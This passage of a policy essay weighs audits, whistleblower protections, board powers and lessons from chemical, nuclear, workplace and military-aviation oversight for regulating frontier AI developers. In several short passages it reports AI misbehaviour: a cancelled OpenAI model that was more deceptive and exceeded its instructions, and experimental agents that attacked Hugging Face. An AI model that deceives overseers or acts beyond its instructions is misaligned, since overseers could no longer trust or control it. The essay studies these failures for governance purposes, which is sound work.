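Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditors also reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest people.

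The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those of plants under the old rules. A standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary from plant to plant. This moderate fall came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

This result matters for the argument about performative compliance because conduct improved without first requiring better motives inside the factories. Gujarat already had mandatory audits, but they were mostly worthless. When the researchers changed who the auditors worked for and had the audits checked, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

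But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so their results can't show, for instance, how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Particulates are also much easier to audit than AI risk. An inspector can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and get a number that everyone accepts. A second team could similarly check M's test score by rerunning the questions, but it would have no true reading to compare with a judgement that M's benefits outweigh its risks. The experiment therefore supports audits of claims much more strongly than audits of safety.

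The American schemes each adopt part of the Gujarat design. AB 1 has the state assign the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act has the company choose and pay its own evaluator, but lets the Department of Commerce order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, which amounts to a repeat measurement. Unlike the inspectors' visits in Gujarat, these checks would happen only when an official ordered them. Checking a small random sample of assessments would be a better deterrent, because no auditor could be sure that her work would go unchecked.

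### Are there enough auditors, and whose side would they be on?

Most of the people best qualified to examine frontier developers work for them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) concedes that the companies have most of the expertise in frontier safety, but argues that the FRONTIER Act would draw it out by creating a market for engineers and evaluators who work elsewhere. That may happen, but markets take time to develop, and the companies can outbid almost anyone for these people.

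The number of auditors is probably less of a problem than their quality. Only a few developers would meet the FRONTIER Act's highest thresholds, and if five companies each needed a permanent team of 20 specialists, the country would need only 100. But METR needed about 11 weeks to examine one question at Anthropic, and a full assessment would also cover weapons, hacking, security and governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations subcontract or form consortia, and the bill allows subcontracting as long as the main assessor remains responsible.

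In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). The first, SB 813, became law on 9 September (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month supporting standards for their field. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire a verifier or evaluator, but a later law could use the registry.

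Capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the companies it is meant to check, is a more serious objection, because the obvious remedies work against each other. The surest way to find a competent auditor is to hire someone who has just left OpenAI or Anthropic, but she may hope to go back. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, which would protect her independence but shrink an already small pool of candidates. Embedded evaluators face a subtler pressure, because after a year of working alongside the people they assess, they may trust their explanations too readily. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, but each newcomer would have to learn the company from scratch.

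Someone other than the audited company could pay the auditor. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first instalment. This copies one of Gujarat's reforms and would free auditors from depending on any single company, but they would still depend on the industry, since the Forum belongs to the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle both accreditation and funding. This seems better, provided the companies have no say in which auditors it supports.

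The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on assessors' fear of losing their licences. An assessor would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be adequately safe, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This gives assessors a strong reason to look for problems, but also a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, so that they can point to the right one afterwards. The bill also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That should attract more assessors, but victims could not sue one that had merely been careless.

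### Secrets and rituals

Companies worry that an auditor could leak model weights, research methods or the details of a biological test. The worry is legitimate, and it grows as the auditor gets more access. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system analyse it and pass on a summary.

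A company can also use security rules to keep an auditor from doing her job. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could stop its procedure auditor from taking notes or removing documents. But any restrictions on a licensed assessor would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the assessor would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. The reporting requirement is especially useful, because if a company hid the ten-attempt run behind a security rule, the assessor would at least have to report that obstacle.

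The public could also lose out through redaction. METR learned a good deal at Anthropic that readers of its assessment could not see. The House of Representatives bill would allow similar redactions, but officials could challenge them, and the department could read the full text to decide whether they were justified. The public would then rely on a government reader instead of the company, which is an improvement if the reader is diligent.

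Another fear is that audits will become the kind of ritual Michael Power described. Audits of procedure are most at risk, because a company can satisfy them with tidy files. CIO Dive, reporting on California's new auditing laws, quotes an expert who says that safety auditing works best against a defined standard. Frontier AI has few such standards, and without them an auditor tends to rely on whatever the company has written down. But a rigid standard would soon go out of date, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did. A reasonable compromise is to let the tests change but fix the auditor's powers in law, such as the right to choose her own tests, interview staff alone and publish her disagreements.

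Lawmakers could cheaply test whether safety judgements are reliable enough to have legal consequences by giving two licensed teams the same model and records, keeping the teams apart, and comparing their reports. If the teams agreed about the model's test scores but reached opposite conclusions about whether it was safe to release, findings about test scores could support a penalty, but an assessor should not lose its licence over its judgement about safety.

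## Can staff and boards hold a company to account from within?

An outside auditor can learn of the biologist's objection to model M only if someone at the company recorded it or is willing to talk. Frontier developers have internal bodies that could hear the objection first, but few of these bodies can stop a release.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can see | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
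| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Test results and safeguards for each model | No, it advises the chief executive |
| Internal audit | Usually the board's audit committee, together with management | Records, systems and staff across the company | No, it reports to the board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation | Safety processes, and what the for-profit company's directors see | Yes |
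| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | What the company and its directors share, and notice of major corporate changes | Not directly, but it elects and removes directors |

### Advisers and internal auditors

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A group like this would be useful in M's case because its members would probably read the whole memo while there was still time to run more tests. But the executives who want to launch appoint the members and can overrule them.

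Internal auditors are employees who check their colleagues' work. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed an internal audit process for AI products. The auditors decide what to examine, map how the product works and who is responsible for it, collect documents, test the product, and weigh the risks before launch. They can see code and training data that a company would rarely show an outsider, and they leave records that others can check later.

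Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), wants auditors to examine the company as well as its products. He borrows the three-lines-of-defence model from corporate governance. At M, the evaluation team would be the first line, because it does the work. Risk specialists who challenge the team would be the second. Internal audit would be the third, and it would tell the board whether the other two are working. An auditor might ask why the framework doesn't specify the number of attempts, and why the executives received only one line of the memo. She couldn't block the launch, but once she had reported these problems to the board, the directors couldn't claim they hadn't been told.

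Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors are good enough to spot bad practice. These problems are a reason to protect the auditors' independence rather than to do without auditors.

### Boards and trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power than an auditor. According to Anthropic, its five trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the Trust would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board, according to a forum comment by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. The trustees have no financial stake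 in Anthropic. Under the 2023 design, however, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The Trust's main power, electing directors, is poorly suited to a dispute over one model. If the trustees thought M needed another month of testing, they could advise the board or elect directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive. Electing new directors would be a drastic response to a disagreement over a test score, and the trustees would have to learn of the disagreement before they could act at all. Their newer power to request an outside review of a Risk Report fits such disputes better, though they had not used it by August 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause seven weeks before it announced the Trust's majority on the board, so that decision doesn't show what the new board would tolerate.

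In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out. A board that wants to use such a drastic power needs the support of some of the staff, and it needs to explain its decision well.

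### OpenAI cancels a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. The model was due to launch in October but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done badly on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model does what people intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task.

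This is good evidence that internal safety work can change a decision worth a lot of money. Someone ran the tests, reported an unwelcome result and was believed. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for this but argues that a private company should not be deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. If executives agreed with their safety staff, the episode also doesn't show whether a committee could stop a release that executives wanted.

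The same staff with the same test results might have had a harder time persuading their managers a year earlier. By that autumn, OpenAI was already under state investigation over the Hugging Face attack and had recently paused training on its most advanced models, so another accident would have done the company serious harm.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Superintelligence means AI much more capable than any human. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused both former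 employers of acting irresponsibly and focusing on beating each other.

The best-known replies came from people still at Anthropic, and they mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both. These were personal statements, but they count against the view that the right attitudes are enough, because Anthropic's senior staff already have the fear that a safety culture is supposed to produce and are still building the technology.

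David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on disclosure. He had led transparency work on the safety team and was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). Explaining his departure in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that, as it sprints between launches, it is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He praised his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. A week later he told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

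OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure that they did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures are sensible, but they do not directly address Robinson's complaint about haste. His job is a reason to take that complaint seriously, since he oversaw the documents that transparency laws now require, and he concluded that the company was not careful enough.

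Neither man gave the public much that it could check. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for offering no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. That is a fair criticism of his evidence but not of his sincerity, since he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares in Anthropic would have vested. Two years earlier, critics had made the same point about an open letter on risk from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the letter short on details, but the signatories had complained in it that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving any.

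### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, thinks staff at frontier AI companies who put safety first should leave. In an open letter published on 8 October (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*), he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with their employers' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to carry on with the research he loved. He says he isn't judging those who stay, but he asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the effort. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit them.

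Bengio concedes there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. The cancelled Astra release supports this, since OpenAI needed capable people to run the tests and interpret the results. Karnofsky recalled that Anthropic's staff also defended its filters by pointing out that the company would have to explain in writing any weakening of them. If everyone willing to make such arguments leaves a company, it will still build models, and the remaining staff will write its safety reports.

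Staying at a company works only if the employee keeps objecting. Coxon described people as nearly resigned, accepting the race as a fact and concentrating on doing their own jobs safely. Jan Leike, who had led superintelligence work at OpenAI, complained when he left in 2024 that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). An employee in that position has information but little influence, and her presence may reassure outsiders more than it should.

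Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton doubts that governments will restrain the companies while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside", and calls for stricter incident reporting, minimum standards for safety frameworks and independent assessments.

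For someone with Benton's skills, this seems the best choice, since outside evaluators are scarce. It can't be the answer for everyone, because evaluators need people inside the companies to tell them where to look. Staff can also press for change without leaving, but even some of those best placed to change these companies from within have asked for outside help. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

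### What SB 53 does for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting information, or punish them for reporting it, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

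If a whistleblower sues over retaliation, she has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

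M's biologist would clearly count as a covered employee. She could report that publishing the 54% score without the 63% would mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which would violate the act. But M's launch is a week away, and the company could lawfully wait up to three months before telling its directors. Nor would the channel hide her identity very well if she was the only biologist on the team. She would do better to go straight to the Attorney General, provided she knew that she could. (The act requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights.)

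Many other people who might notice a problem fall outside the definition. An engineer who maintains the computers might see an agent where it shouldn't be, but may not be covered because safety incidents aren't part of the job. Earlier drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors and unpaid advisers, who do some of the testing of frontier models. Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" is an overstatement, because the law does protect the biologist, and California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations of the law. The gap is widest for an employee outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but legal.

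SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. If Coxon had published internal emails, as Fortune's commentator wanted, the act would not have protected him. This limit is reasonable, since an employee could mistakenly release details of a biological test. But it means the public will usually get a general warning, while the evidence goes to an official who may say nothing about it.

### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

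State officials reached further into OpenAI in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI had begun as a charity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so the company needed both of them not to object. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, published these terms among others:

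- OpenAI's non-profit foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
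- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.

California's SB 53 requires a company to describe its governance but doesn't give anyone the power to halt a release. The restructuring terms give that power to a named committee, and give its chair a way to find out what is going on. They would also help with M, because a committee that can halt a release even when a model is within the thresholds doesn't have to win the argument about whether 54% or 63% is the right score.

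The terms still let most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board, where they supervise themselves. And the committee can act only on what it knows. When OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, the committee had authority over safety practices during development, but it could not respond to an attack that OpenAI had not noticed.

The attorneys general could bargain for all this only because OpenAI had charitable assets to protect. They had no comparable leverage over Google or Meta. A legislature could require every large developer to have a safety committee with the same powers. The companies would struggle to argue that the idea is untested, since OpenAI has already accepted it.

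### Can culture be legislated?

Robinson argues that specific rules and new laws are not enough. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and busy airports, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He is right that no law can make an evaluator curious or an executive patient, but a law can require the procedures, staffing and time that make up much of what he recommends.

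In M's case, the law can't make the team's leader want to know what a novice could do with ten answers, but it can give an internal auditor the right to see every test run and require the company to attach the biologist's written dissent to whatever the executives receive. It can also let a board committee delay the launch, and it can protect the biologist's job if she calls the Attorney General. She would then need less courage to object, and executives who overruled her could not claim they hadn't been told.

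How well these arrangements work still depends on people's attitudes. A committee of incurious directors will approve whatever reaches it, and a hotline can become a symbol of compliance, as grievance procedures did in the companies Edelman studied. But the right attitudes are not enough either. Hubinger and his colleagues care about the danger, but their concern alone gives them no power to stop their own company, let alone its rivals.

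Legislators could check whether an anonymous reporting channel is merely symbolic by requiring each company to publish how many safety reports it received and how many of them changed a decision. A count of zero would be hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. But if a company had lost control of its agents 80 times and received no internal reports, that would suggest the channel wasn't working.

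## What happened in other industries that faced the same choice?

Other dangerous industries have also had to choose between voluntary promises and legal rules, and researchers have had decades to study the results. Five well-known cases differ in who set companies' obligations and who, if anyone, checked that companies met them.

| Industry | Who created the duty | Who checked | Kind of evidence |
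|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | A trade association | Nobody outside the company | Comparison of about 1,500 firms |
| Air pollution | Companies themselves, on top of a binding law | Regulators, more closely at some plants than others | Comparison of plants over ten years |
| Workplace safety | The state | State inspectors, at workplaces chosen at random | Natural experiment with 818 workplaces |
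| Military aviation | The British Ministry of Defence | A paid independent adviser | Inquiry into one crash |
| Nuclear power | An industry body | Staff from other plants, with a regulator behind them | Study of one industry |

### A promise that nobody checked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms hurt careful ones too. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

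Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities rather than results, much as SB 53 does. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much, and it could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association, which had never expelled a member for falling short.

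King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of the Responsible Care program reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The program had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but these firms were large and owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity. They took the weights from the size of accidental spill that requires an emergency response, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant on the difference:

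*Relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions*

Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members began to improve faster while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a "smoke screen", because membership made a company look responsible and so made it harder for outsiders to tell which companies were.

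The finding that members did worse is uncertain. When King and Lenox ran a stricter test, which compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than their rivals. It is safer to conclude that there is no sign the programme made its members improve faster than other firms, which is still a poor result given the effort behind it.

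Frontier developers' voluntary frameworks have one advantage over Responsible Care, which is that each company writes its own, and the differences are informative, as SaferAI's scores showed. A law that made every company fill in the same template might hide those differences. The chemical data, by contrast, was useful because every plant reported the same quantities and outsiders could compare them. Legislators who want standardized reporting would do better to standardize measurements than wording.

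King and Lenox could do their study only because the federal government had been collecting reports of toxic emissions from individual plants since 1987. Mandatory disclosure let outsiders judge a voluntary programme. In 2002 an industry representative told a student newspaper that the association had since replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the research played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

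### Does it help if someone is watching?

Plants covered by America's Clean Air Act were regulated by law and had also made their own promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied a sample of these plants from 1993 to 2003 to find out when organisations that commit to regulating themselves follow through.

Organisations were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to do so.

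One explanation for why surveillance helps and threats don't is that a company that volunteers freely probably employs people who want the commitment to work. Close surveillance gives these people more influence inside the company, and they worry less about being undercut if competitors are watched too. A company that volunteers under threat may only want the threat to go away.

This is some of the best evidence for the view that good conduct has to come from within, since a company's motives seem to have made a difference. But it doesn't support leaving companies alone, because the ones that most need to improve also make the least reliable promises. Every plant in the sample already had to obey the Clean Air Act, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

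If AI companies behave like these plants, SB 53 does nearly the opposite of what worked there, because it threatens penalties but provides for no inspections. The earliest safety frameworks came closer in one respect, because companies adopted them before any law required it, but regulators weren't monitoring companies then either.

The study's main weakness is that these conditions were not assigned at random. Companies decided whether to make a commitment and regulators decided whom to watch, so the plants that received close attention may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their behavior. Research on workplace inspections has the same problem. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate. For instance, if inspectors go where people have been getting hurt, inspections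 may appear to do harm even when they help.

California's workplace safety agency happened to solve this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or a firm's chance of staying in business.

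Both groups had to obey the same safety rules, so the experiment measured what inspections add to existing law. Workplaces became safer after an inspection even though employers already knew the rules and faced penalties for breaking them. This complements the Gujarat experiment, in which factories polluted less once their auditors had reason to tell the truth.

It is hard to generalize from these workplaces to OpenAI, though. They belonged to single-plant firms in one state, according to the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute (2012). And nobody can recognize a safe model as clearly as a safety inspector can recognize a properly guarded machine.

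### A required document that nobody read properly

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry, and the British government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

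The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the aircraft, which should have prevented the crash. Its regulations required one for every military aircraft, to show by reasoned argument and evidence that potentially catastrophic hazards had been found and dealt with. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry project team did the third, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

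All three organisations failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The project team didn't read the reports carefully, and later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. (Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the summary of these findings.) Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years.

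This is a clear case of performative compliance. A mandate, a long document and an independent adviser did not make the aircraft any safer. The failure resembles the hypothetical case of model M, in which executives approved the model's release based on one line from a memo. In both cases, the file contained a warning that the people who signed off had not read.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep the requirement. His speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be much shorter and to involve the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' base had known that the aircraft's safety case existed.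 Britain's armed forces still write safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual on them, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod's as an example of what to avoid.

Some of this advice applies easily to AI. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its compliance framework, but by Haddon-Cave's reasoning the evaluators who test the models should have a major part in writing that framework. His criticism of auditors could easily apply to Illinois's audits of procedure too. He quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

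But the Nimrod Review describes one disaster. Successful safety cases, such as one that prompts an engineer to move a dangerous pipe, don't lead to inquiries, so a reader who knew only the inquiries would think that safety cases always fail. Critics accused Michael Power of similar selectivity in his examples of auditing. The Ministry also supervised itself, since it bought the aircraft, flew them and wrote the regulations. The case is therefore better evidence against mandates without independent enforcement than against mandates in general.

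### Peer pressure with a regulator behind it

American nuclear companies had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's safety. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, they feared that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

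US nuclear plants pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced operators to inspect them. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the government's regulator, says membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant that didn't belong would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A federal law also makes the plants, in effect, insure one another, so each company has money at stake in how the others run their reactors.

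King and Lenox compared INPO with Responsible Care to explain why only INPO seemed to work. INPO had fewer members, and they competed less because the government regulated electricity. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable regulator to turn to, and antitrust law limited how far it could punish members itself.

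Peers and regulators may also be good at different things. According to an account published by the American Nuclear Society, the commission long believed that it should regulate "power plants not people", because closely supervising management would weaken a company's sense that safety was its own job. After Three Mile Island and a series of mishaps elsewhere, the commission began to judge management as well, and its relationship with the industry became highly adversarial. A visiting operator from another plant could probably raise concerns about management with less conflict.

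It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because there were no plants outside the scheme to compare with its members, and the regulator and the technology were changing too. The scheme also missed problems at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where managers repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart sooner. Corrosion eventually left a layer only a quarter of an inch thick holding in the cooling water, and Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island.

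Sources also disagree about how much of a threat the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posed to the plants. POGO's watchdog report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes a commission official complaining in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If that was true, either the plants' pressure on each other achieved a lot with little help from the commission, or safety improved less than Rees believed. The shutdown order shows that the threat was real at least once.

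The industry testing body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed would resemble Responsible Care if it could only advise its members. It would be much closer to INPO if it had to report bad results to an official who could suspend the model. Members would then have a reason to take its private warnings seriously, and the government would gain the help of testers it could not easily hire.

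### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

**There are very few frontier developers.** King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, and Levine and colleagues studied 818 workplaces. Nobody can run a study like that on a handful of companies, each with its own history, so evidence about AI laws will probably consist of case studies for a long time. An inspectorate would have to visit every large developer, but it could still pick at random which model, test or week to examine.

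Peer pressure should be easier among frontier AI developers because there are so few of them that everyone can see who isn't doing their share. But they compete much harder than the nuclear companies did. A nuclear operator lost very little by helping another plant fix a valve, while a Google researcher who spent a month inside OpenAI would learn things worth a great deal of money. Unlike the nuclear companies, AI developers also don't insure each other. If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, Anthropic would suffer from public anger and new laws, but it wouldn't have to pay any of the damages.

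**AI also changes faster than these industries did.** The Nimrod's dangerous duct dated from about 1969, so a competent engineer had more than 30 years to find it. King and Lenox used ten years of data about plants that changed fairly slowly. A ten-year study of AI would cover many generations of models and several versions of every law, and its results would describe companies that no longer worked that way. Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases sat on shelves applies even more to AI, because a safety case that took four years to write would be useless for a model on sale for six months.

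**Harm is much harder to measure in AI.** Researchers studying other industries could count injuries and pounds of arsenic. King and Lenox note that the industry they studied was one of the most closely measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has nothing like a toxic release inventory. The nearest equivalents are benchmark scores, which measure ability rather than harm, and incident reports, where companies decide for themselves what counts as an incident.

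**The outcomes that matter most are rare and extreme.** King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because they happen too seldom to reveal much about a firm. The problem is worse for catastrophes, as some invented figures show. Suppose that each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a new law cuts this to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is:

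*Without the law: 0.99^50, or about 61%*

*With the law: 0.995^50, or about 78%*

Suppose a law halves the risk of a disaster that was already unlikely to happen in any given decade. A decade without a disaster would then be very little evidence of whether the law had worked, because it was the most likely outcome even without the law. The people responsible for the Nimrod aircraft made this mistake when they took 30 years of flying as proof that it was safe.

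Success also has to be judged differently when the possible outcomes are extreme. A 9% fall in workplace injuries is well worth having, because it spares many people and the agency can try for more the next year. The same percentage reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills millions would leave nearly all of the danger in place. Inspection could therefore pass every test that Levine and colleagues set for it and still fall far short of what frontier AI needs.

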